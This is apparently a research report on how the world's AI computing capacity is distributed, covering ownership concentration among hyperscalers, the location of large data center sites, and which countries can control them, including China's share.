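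*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both labs are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet demand while the largest projects are under construction. If those figures refer to IT power, a site of that size with GB300s would have about 20,000 to 30,000 H100e, enough to count as service-scale. However, more of the labs' capacity could end up at sites that Epoch AI's database does not list.

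## How concentrated ownership is among firms

Five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the owners' percentage shares, is about 1,250. A single owner would score the maximum of 10,000. US competition authorities generally call a market with a score of 1,250 moderately concentrated. The five companies' share rose through 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia's sales in 2026 suggest that it has since fallen by a few percentage points.

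### How the estimates work

Chip makers don't publish lists of their customers, and most buyers don't disclose how many chips they own. Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset estimates the number of chips sold from each chip maker's revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners. Custom chips are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Huawei Ascend to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because they have many buyers.

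For most of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so adding Meta's purchases brings the total to about 60%. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia included Meta and still put the group's share at slightly over half. Epoch AI therefore lowered the five companies' share to 53% for that quarter.

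Analysts' estimates then split the total among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Since data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, Microsoft's share of them was:

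19% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 21.6%

Epoch AI uses 21%. It then adjusts for the hyperscalers' 5 to 10% discount, which gets them more chips for the same money:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of sales and d is their discount. If h is one half, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06, so 21% of the revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips.

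Epoch AI used capital spending to check its estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Meta accounted for about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which is unlikely because AI was presumably driving the increase in that spending. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft at 21% and put Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7 to 8%. Capital spending is less informative for Amazon and Google because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon builds warehouses too.

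The last step is a simulation in which each run draws random values for the number of chips sold and each buyer's share, within ranges that reflect the evidence. The published estimate is the median of all the runs, and the 90% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when one company is almost certainly ahead. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all its customers probably have more, and their order stays the same.

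The estimate of the five companies' combined share is more reliable than the estimates for each company. Nvidia's statements limit what the combined share could be, but the most recent company-by-company estimates that Epoch AI found are from early 2025.

Nvidia began to report hyperscale revenue separately in 2026, which allows a partial check of Epoch AI's 60% figure. For the quarter that ended in July 2026, S&P Global (2026) gives $48.7 billion from hyperscale customers, up 102% from a year earlier, and $40.3 billion from everyone else, up 138%. These numbers imply that hyperscale customers made up 59% of the total in the same quarter of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure. The same calculation gives 69% for the following quarter, about which Nvidia had made no statement at the time. If the 69% applies to Epoch AI's five companies, their share of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 was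 about one percentage point above the published estimate.

### The five largest owners

Epoch AI measures the rise in the five companies' share, from 63% to 71%, starting in the first quarter of 2024. It starts there because it has no data on Google's TPUs before 2023, and shares based on less than a year of purchases are unstable. Chips sold before 2024 make up less than a tenth of the total, so the 71% mostly reflects what companies bought in 2024 and 2025.

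Google has the most AI computing capacity because of its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100s, of which TPUs provided almost 4 million. Microsoft had roughly 17% of the world total, helped by large purchases from both AMD and Nvidia. Amazon had about 12%, Meta 11.5% and Oracle 5.5%, though Amazon and Meta are too close to rank with confidence. Nvidia supplied most of the capacity of these four companies.

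Epoch AI has published lower figures for the same five companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI put their share at about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, and other texts from that month said "over 60%". The difference comes mainly from an error that Epoch AI corrected on April 15. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e:

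with the error: 14.2 million ÷ 21 million ≈ 68%

without the error: 14.2 million ÷ 20 million = 71%

The five companies' own chips are the same in both lines. The figure to use is 71%, and its difference from "two thirds" does not reflect a change in ownership.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published ownership shares still ended with the last quarter of 2025.

### The HHI

Calculating the HHI requires every owner's share, but small owners add almost nothing to it. In the table, each company's squared share is its contribution to the index.

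| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.4 million | 12% | 144 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.1 million | 5.5% | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 550,000 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | just over 5% | up to 27 |
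| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% | up to 66 |

The eight named companies contribute 1,246 points to the HHI. The Chinese group would add 27 if it were a single company, and much less if many companies share the chips. "Everyone else" would add at most 66 if none of these owners is larger than CoreWeave. The HHI is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,340, and the lower end is more realistic because both groups contain many owners.

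Google accounts for half of the HHI, so the uncertainty about its TPUs affects it most. Epoch AI's 90% interval for them is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. With all other holdings unchanged, the HHI would be about 1,150 at the low end and about 1,320 at the high end.

For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. According to the National Law Review, the competition agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged company a share above 30%. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms that these guidelines still shape merger reviews. The previous guidelines, from 2010, counted any market below 1,500 as unconcentrated, which would have included AI chip ownership.

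A merger of two owners raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If Google bought Microsoft, the HHI would rise by 2 × 25 × 17 = 850 points to about 2,100, well inside the highest band. A merger of Microsoft and Amazon would add 408 points and create an owner with a 29% share, just below both limits.

These comparisons are only illustrative. A competition agency would look at a market in which companies sell something to customers, such as cloud computing, but Meta and Google use many of their chips themselves. Nobody has published enough data to calculate each cloud company's share of the AI computing that is rented out.

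An HHI of 1,250 is consistent with a top-five share of 71%, although the 71% sounds like much stronger concentration. The HHI depends on how the top five companies divide that 71%, which the top-five share ignores. If each had 14.2%, together they would contribute only about 1,010 points to the HHI, whereas one company with 71% would contribute 5,041. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same score, which is eight here.

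The top-five share is more useful to a government that wants to monitor most of the world's AI chips, because it shows how few companies the government would need to deal with. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX brings the total to 78%. The HHI is more useful for judging whether one owner could cut off customers who had no other supplier. A lab that lost access to Google's chips could turn to several other large owners if they had free capacity and its software ran on their chips.

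### Other ways to measure concentration

In August 2026, Synergy Research Group found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 57% of the data center capacity of the 21 hyperscale companies it tracks, counting ordinary computing as well as AI. Their share of AI chips is similar, at about 54%. The smaller companies rank quite differently on the two measures. Synergy ranks Meta fourth, followed by Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple, ByteDance and CoreWeave. Alibaba and Tencent each rank above Oracle, but Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together have slightly less AI capacity than Oracle.

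Synergy doesn't publish each company's share, but the top three's combined 57% share implies an HHI of at least 1,190 among the 21 hyperscale companies. The HHI would be that low only if the top three had equal shares and the other 18 split the rest equally. Hyperscale companies have only 48% of all data center capacity, so the top three have about 27% of the total, and the HHI across all data centers could be as low as 270.

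The six listed sites above 500,000 H100e each have a different chip owner. SpaceX has the largest share of their combined capacity, with 27% at Colossus 2, followed by Oracle with 19% at Abilene, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft with 14 or 15% each. Google, the largest owner overall, has the smallest share, at 12%, because it spreads its chips over many sites. The HHI for these six sites is about 1,820, just above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, the HHI for six owners can't be below 1,667, even if their shares are equal, so the high score mainly reflects the small number of sites.

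Concentration is lowest when measured by who uses the chips. The five leading labs used about 38% of the working chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, the largest, used 11%. Together the five contribute only about 330 points to the HHI, though other large users could add more. Treating those five labs as the whole market raises the HHI to about 2,200, because it leaves out the other 62% of the chips.

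| What is measured | Largest share | Combined share of the leaders | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 71% (five companies) | 1,250 to 1,340 |
| Hyperscale capacity, August 2026 | at least 19% | 57% (three companies) | at least 1,190 |
| Six largest AI sites, November 2026 | SpaceX, 27% | 88% (five companies) | 1,820 |
| Working AI chips by lab, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | 38% (five labs) | at least 330 |

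The low concentration among users may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach the capacity that outside forecasts gave for the end of 2026, each will have about 15% of today's working chips. Together, the two labs would contribute about 450 points, more than all five did a year earlier. Their multi-year contracts also make it hard for the cloud companies that own the chips to give them to anyone else.

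### The other 29%

CoreWeave is probably the largest owner after the five hyperscalers, and the estimate of its chips is unusually good. The company disclosed having 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the added power to chips, assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models that Nvidia was selling. This gives about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. The full estimate of 852,000 also includes chips bought but not yet installed.

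CoreWeave's reported 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion supports the estimate. At rental prices of $2 an hour for each Hopper chip and $3 for each Blackwell chip, with 80% of them in use, the fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year.

CoreWeave's capacity more than tripled in 2025, but the world total also tripled, so its share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3%. The company forecast that it would reach about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If all the added power went to B300s, CoreWeave would have about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

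SpaceX has grown faster than the market. Its two Memphis sites had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and have about 1.76 million now, or 5% of the 36 million running worldwide. SpaceX may have caught up with CoreWeave. It also now rents out part of its capacity, which makes it more like a neocloud than it was a year ago.

The remaining 16% belongs to smaller neoclouds, companies, governments and unidentified buyers. It also includes some Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI has shown as a separate category since late April. Each owner's share is unknown, but even large errors in estimating these shares would barely change the HHI. If one unidentified company held 4% of the total, a quarter of this group's share, it would contribute only 16 points.

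Neoclouds are also less independent than the ownership figures suggest, because they rent many of their chips to hyperscalers. Epoch AI counts the chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave as CoreWeave's. If 72% of CoreWeave's chips counted as Microsoft's instead, matching Microsoft's probable share of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, Microsoft would have about 20% of the world total, the five hyperscalers would have 74%, and the HHI would rise by about 100 points.

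### Whether ownership is spreading

In early 2026, Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers had led its growth in the latest quarter. In August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected them to account for roughly half of the data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Their share was somewhat below half in the quarter that ended in October 2026, when they bought $47.5 billion of data center products and hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*).

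| Quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue | Other data center revenue | Other customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24 billion | $17 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | $35 billion | $16 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43 billion | $32 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The first three rows are calculated from growth rates in later reports. The April row differs from what Nvidia first published. CIO Dive reported at the time that hyperscale revenue was $38 billion, half of the total. But Estrada reports that it grew 13% the next quarter, to about $49 billion, which implies $43 billion in the April quarter. Nvidia probably moved some customers into the hyperscale category between the two reports. For the same reason, the table omits Nvidia's statement that hyperscalers made up slightly over half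 of sales in the January quarter.

Sales to other customers grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 71% for hyperscale customers. These growth rates overstate the shift towards other customers, because the quarter ending in October 2025 was unusually weak for them. Their share of sales has risen by only three percentage points since July 2025.

Nvidia's categories also don't match Epoch AI's. Its hyperscale category covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which may include more companies than Epoch AI's five. Its other category covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. A neocloud that buys chips to rent to Microsoft probably falls in this second category, so some of the apparent spread comes from hyperscalers renting chips instead of buying them.

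Even so, Nvidia's sales imply that the five hyperscalers' share of all AI chips has probably stopped rising. Hyperscale customers made up 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter, or about 58% of its chips after adjusting for their discount. If Nvidia still supplies about 66% of new capacity, the most that hyperscalers could be getting is:

66% × 58% + 34% ≈ 72%

The five would reach this maximum only if they got every chip that Nvidia didn't make, but Huawei sells to Chinese companies and Anthropic has begun to acquire TPUs. If the five got 65% of the 16 million H100e added as the world total grew from 20 million to 36 million, their share would have fallen to about 68%.

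Google's chips are the main reason to doubt that decline. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much capacity as in the second. Those shipments were half as large as Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025. If custom chips are replacing Nvidia's, hyperscalers could increase their share of the world's capacity while buying a smaller share of Nvidia's products.

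But Google no longer receives every TPU. Early in 2026, Epoch AI expected 10 to 20% of the year's TPUs to go to Anthropic, based on a target of 1 gigawatt. That would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. A financing vehicle bought TPUs to lease to Anthropic, but under Epoch AI's informal rule, Anthropic could count as their owner and rank among the ten largest owners.

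Neoclouds' growth depends partly on Nvidia, which invests in them so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) puts Nvidia's cloud and data center lease commitments at $102 billion, including $32 billion in direct agreements with neoclouds. He also reports that Nvidia is becoming more selective and wants neoclouds to bring their own capital and powered buildings. Hyperscalers can pay for chips with income from their other businesses, but most neoclouds can't. If Nvidia's support shrinks, smaller neoclouds will probably grow more slowly, and larger ones such as CoreWeave may gain.

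Nvidia still gives large neoclouds early access to new hardware. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle as companies already running Vera Rubin racks, with SpaceX due to follow. This early access helps the largest neoclouds compete with hyperscalers for the labs' business but does little for the dozens of smaller ones.

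## Where the sites stand and which countries control them

A country can control AI capacity by hosting the site, by being home to the company that owns the chips, or by regulating who can buy them. The United States leads in all three. Malaysia has one of the largest AI sites in the world, but its control over that site comes only from hosting it.

### Three kinds of control

The first two kinds of control have separate bases in international law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Norway could order a data center on its soil to stop running a model. If an American company operated the data center, the US government could give that company the same order or the opposite one. If the orders conflicted,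 the outcome would depend on each government's power to enforce its order and on whether the company cooperated.

A government that refuses an export license can stop a site from adding or replacing chips, but it cannot switch off the chips already there. Richardson and colleagues therefore see regulating the companies that run the chips as a useful addition to export controls, because it can also cover installed chips.

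| Kind of control | What it allows a government to do | US share of world AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspect the site, cut its power or order it to stop | about 75%, March 2025 |
| Ownership | Give orders to the company, even about sites abroad | at least 79%, end of 2025 |
| Chip supply | Refuse new chips or attach conditions to them | about 95%, end of 2025 |

The location figure comes from the older, much less complete catalogue of AI supercomputers. The ownership figure is the combined share of the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla, and it is a minimum because some of the smaller owners are also American. The supply figure is derived from Chinese companies' share of the world's capacity, which was just over 5% and included every Huawei chip. American companies designed nearly all the rest.

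Taiwan and the Netherlands, like the United States, have power over the supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the most advanced machines for printing them. The Taiwanese or Dutch government could stop the supply of new chips, including those for American sites.

### Counts by location

Most of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. In July, when the database had just over 60 sites, only three were in China, but the number of Chinese sites is disputed.

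Site counts by country are biased in both directions. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold abroad, which raises the foreign count, but the database probably misses more sites in countries with few public permits.

In August 2026, Synergy Research Group found that 20 markets had 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI. Fifteen of those markets are in the United States, four are in the Asia-Pacific region, and one, Dublin, is in Europe. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together have 17% of world capacity. The next 20 markets, which include more outside the United States, have another 19%, and the rest of the world has 21%.

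The number of markets outside the United States in the top 20 has fallen from seven to five in two years. In the past year, Tokyo, Sydney and South Carolina dropped out, and Indiana, Tennessee and Guangdong replaced them. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have moved down because of local limits on building. Capacity in Texas grew 71% in a year, about twice the world average of 36%.

Synergy's ranking mixes whole states, such as Oregon and Iowa, with cities, such as Dallas-Fort Worth. Dividing a state into several markets lowers its rank, so the ranking shows where capacity clusters but compares states poorly. It also reflects older cloud computing. Northern Virginia ranks first, but Epoch AI lists more than twice as many sites in Texas as in Virginia.

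AI computing seems to be more concentrated in the United States than cloud computing in general. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2025 Synergy estimate that the United States had 54% of the world's cloud capacity, compared with 75% for AI supercomputers. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is large. It is also consistent with Synergy's finding that Texas, Indiana and Tennessee, which all have very large AI sites, are among the fastest-growing markets.

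### Cloud regions with AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the University of Oxford checked where cloud companies offer AI chips to customers. They listed all the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023 and looked up which of five Nvidia chips, from the 2017 V100 to the H100, each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

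Of 187 regions, 101 offered at least one of the chips, across 30 countries. China had 27 of these regions and the United States had 22, but the American regions had much newer hardware. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. The researchers called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited mainly to inference the "Compute South", and those with none "Compute Deserts".

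*人工智能计算主权* (a Chinese-language listing of a paper on AI compute sovereignty), the second study by the same team, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, also recorded the nationality of the cloud company and of the chip designer. It added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the total to nine. Together, the nine had about 70% of the global cloud market.

| | October 2023 | Second study, 2025 |
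|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Regions with AI chips in the US | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the EU | 9 | 27 |

The 2025 column comes from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 2023 figure of nine EU regions is the sum of the member states' entries, although the study's own EU total is 11. Other accounts of the second study give the number of countries as 32 or 34, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

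The second study covered more companies and may have classified chips differently, so changes between the two columns don't reliably show a trend. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with GPUs, all V100s. In the second study, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in a public cloud. Cloud companies may have removed the old chips from the other three countries, or the researchers may have stopped counting those chips.

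Ownership is much more concentrated than location. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 abroad, more than half of all the regions outside the country. European companies ran at most six of the 27 in the EU. Only the United States, China and a few European countries have both the data centers and domestic companies to run them.

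American and Chinese companies ran 95% of the regions in the study, but their share among all providers is probably lower, because the researchers chose which companies to include and left out CoreWeave, Oracle and hundreds of smaller firms. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, generalizes these results too far when it states that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work.

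Region counts are also a poor measure of capacity, because a region counts once whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The United States had a fifth of the regions with AI chips in the second study, but about three quarters of AI supercomputer performance. The companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would give a figure. But the experts expected American regions to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

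Export controls explain only part of the difference in hardware. US rules kept the H100 out of China, and most Chinese regions used the V100, which the rules did not cover. But most other countries also had old chips, even though the United States had not banned sales to them. One expert thought new GPUs went to North America first.

The OECD has since automated the method. Its software queries cloud companies for the chips available in each zone rather than each region. OECD's *AI compute* grades each zone by the best chip it offers. The top grade includes both the A100 from 2020 and the B300, so a top-graded zone may have no chips suited to a model the size of Kimi K3. Like the original studies, the update does not show how many chips a zone has.

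### Where closed models are offered

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud publish lists of the regions where customers can use closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Counting the countries on these lists would show where the models are sold, which is different from where they run.

A request goes first to the region the customer selects. Bedrock's cross-region inference option can then pass it to another region that has free chips. The customer can limit this to regions in the same part of the world or allow almost any region. Azure has similar "data zone" and "global" options, and Google has a global endpoint. A company in Seoul could therefore use a model through a Korean region while the chips that produce the answer are in Oregon.

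Moving requests between regions lets cloud companies offer a model widely without installing thousands of new chips in each one. One expert in the first Oxford study said that hyperscalers give the impression of handling any workload in any region, when the supply of GPUs is very limited in some regions.

The second Oxford study found chips suited to training in the public cloud regions of only 24 of its 33 countries. These chips are also the most likely to have enough memory for a frontier model, so 24 is a rough upper limit on the number of countries where the models could have run in public cloud regions. Some of the 24 may have had such chips only from Chinese or European cloud companies, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably run closed frontier models in fewer than 24 countries in 2025. They have added regions since then, but their sales lists would be a poor way to update the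 figure.

Customers can also rent chips abroad directly. The Decoder describes Kenyan startups that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. These startups can use frontier hardware, but Kenya's government has none of the three kinds of control over it.

### The DayOne sites in Johor

Epoch AI's database includes two sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Both sites, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to DayOne, a company based in Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts Nusajaya, the larger site, at 473 megawatts of IT power and 584,000 H100e. That would make it the seventh site in the world with more than 500,000 H100e.

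That estimate is less certain than those for the largest American sites. More than half of the H100e are in four buildings that looked nearly finished in April. Epoch AI allowed six months for completion, so it counts them from October 2. It also assumes most of the chips are B300s, at about 1,300 H100e per megawatt. At Nvidia's power rating for the B300, the site would have only about 470,000 H100e.

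Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, but it is probably not DayOne. The company rents out space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers under contracts of 10 to 15 years (杨 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*). Its borrowing is consistent with this. Bank financing for Johor totals 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Epoch AI's standard costs imply about $5.7 billion for the buildings at Nusajaya and $12.3 billion for the servers and networking, so the loans could pay for the buildings but not the chips as well.

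Reuters' *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026) reports that DayOne filed for a US share sale on October 5. The filing gives some evidence about the tenants. One unnamed customer provided nearly 70% of the company's revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The Information identified it as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). Oracle was second, with about 15% in the first half of 2026.

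These shares are for the whole company, which operates in ten markets, but Nusajaya is so large that they limit who could be there. DayOne had 962 megawatts in service in September. If revenue is proportional to power, then:

capacity of all other customers = 962 MW × 15% ≈ 144 MW

Even if all those customers were at Nusajaya, they would fill less than a third of its 473 megawatts, so ByteDance and Oracle probably use most of the site. The main doubt is about the newest buildings, which opened after the period the revenue figures cover. ByteDance's share of DayOne's future contracts is below 50%, so other companies may have taken some of the space in those buildings.

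ByteDance has booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, though some of that capacity may not be built yet. 杨 writes that it is for video and online shopping, so Nusajaya may do little work with frontier models today.

Malaysia could order the site to shut down. Singapore has authority over DayOne, China over ByteDance, and the United States over Oracle and the supply of Nvidia's chips. No single country's investors own a majority of DayOne. The American investment firm Coatue and entities linked to the Asian investor Hillhouse each own about 19.5%, and DayOne's former parent, the Chinese data center company GDS, owns 19.4%.

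Chinese companies may not own the chips, even though ByteDance uses them heavily. US rules restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, so if the site does have B300s for ByteDance, another company may own them and rent them out. Export rules written for sales do not automatically cover renting. Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted that in 2023 the US government was already considering limits on cloud services for Chinese AI developers.

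### American capacity in Europe and elsewhere

In the data that Globaia republished, CoreWeave's site in Norway has about 20,100 B200s, or 50,800 H100e, in a 42-megawatt building that belongs to the Norwegian company Bulk. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave rents the whole building because Bulk's announced dates match the construction. The data lists OpenAI as the user, but only speculatively. Norway has control because the site is on its territory and it has authority over the landlord. The United States has authority over the chip owner, the supplier and, if OpenAI is the user, the lab.

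The Oxford studies would not include any of this because they do not cover CoreWeave. In October 2023 they found one cloud region in Norway, with no GPUs. They also omit Nusajaya, because a building rented by a few large customers is not a public cloud region.

| Site | Country | Chip owner | Known or likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | ByteDance (China) and Oracle (US) |
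| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave (US) | Possibly OpenAI (US) |
| Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | Google (US) | Google (US) |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale (UK) | Microsoft (US) |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | Firmus (Australia) | Unknown |

All five sites use chips designed by American companies. Melbourne is the only site whose chip owner is known to be from the host country. Firmus announced 18,400 GB300s there, equivalent to about 46,500 H100s. Epoch AI counts them from August 9, an estimate based on a May image in which the building did not look quite finished.

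Richardson and colleagues tried to measure foreign control more broadly. They collected 775 data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value of $360 billion. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its projects.

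Projects worth 36% of the total have no identified operator, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The figures include planned projects and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. They are good evidence that American companies run a large part of the expensive capacity abroad, but they don't measure how many AI chips those companies have in each country.

European governments have begun to respond through law. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive uses. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the aim as effectively keeping non-European companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. American suppliers sell "sovereign" services, promising customers more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of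 AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control over computing and data, but often change how a country depends on foreign companies. A French company running Nvidia chips in Paris would satisfy a rule about ownership but still need American approval for its next shipment of chips.

### The Gulf

The Gulf states started with almost no cloud GPUs. The first Oxford study found eight cloud regions in Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in October 2023. Only one, in Saudi Arabia, offered any of the GPUs the study covered, and those were V100s.

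The best-known project since then is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 was to build a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. If it uses GB300 chips, that first phase would have roughly 150,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents, depending on whether the 200 megawatts include cooling. The announcement alone is not evidence that any of those chips are running.

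The project also shows how a government can influence a site abroad by controlling its supply of chips. The Decoder reports that the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. The Emirates will have authority over the land the site stands on, but American companies will operate the site, and the US government can set conditions for each new shipment of chips.

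Emirati companies also have capacity outside the Gulf. G42's subsidiary Core42 is a tenant at Lake Mariner in New York State. The usual positions are reversed there, because the tenant is foreign and the United States has authority over both the location and the chip supply.

### Public programs by what is running

Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Center for a New American Security. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects it tracks, but this category includes some programs that add no chips and only give researchers access to computing. An announcement can also come years before a data center opens.

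Chip sales are better evidence of existing capacity. Sovereign AI projects outside the United States accounted for 15% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of all the AI capacity sold that year, those projects would account for about a tenth of the total. Private companies own most of them, so the host country has control over the location but only sometimes over the owner.

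The public sector owned less than a fifth of AI supercomputer performance in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the UK, Germany and Japan as having only marginal roles, despite their strong history in supercomputing.

Europe's JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, is among the largest public machines now running. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. It is above the service-scale cut-off, so a European public body could serve an open-weight frontier model to many users if it set aside scientific work. But JUPITER has less than half the capacity of CoreWeave's one building in Norway, and less than 0.1% of the world total.

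India and Brazil are also funding domestic data centers. In Africa, the private company Cassava Technologies plans five data centers with support from Nvidia and Google. Cassava estimates that these five would meet only a fraction of the continent's needs, according to The Decoder.

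## China's sites and the dispute over their number

Chinese companies probably own between 5% and 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. China probably has 25 to 60 service-scale sites and one to five very large ones. Published estimates appear to vary more widely than this because they use different units, dates and definitions. Official Chinese totals, which seem enormous, amount to about 9% of the world's capacity when converted to H100 equivalents.

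### Chip sales and the 2025 catalogue

The lowest estimate comes from chip sales. Epoch AI added up the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers had bought, which came to about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5% of the world total. That year, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing capacity, because official Nvidia exports paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, capacity rented abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

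The share based on sales has probably changed little since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia makes 23 million H100e. If two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output was running by early December, Chinese companies would have about 1.7 million of the world's 36 million H100e, or 5%.

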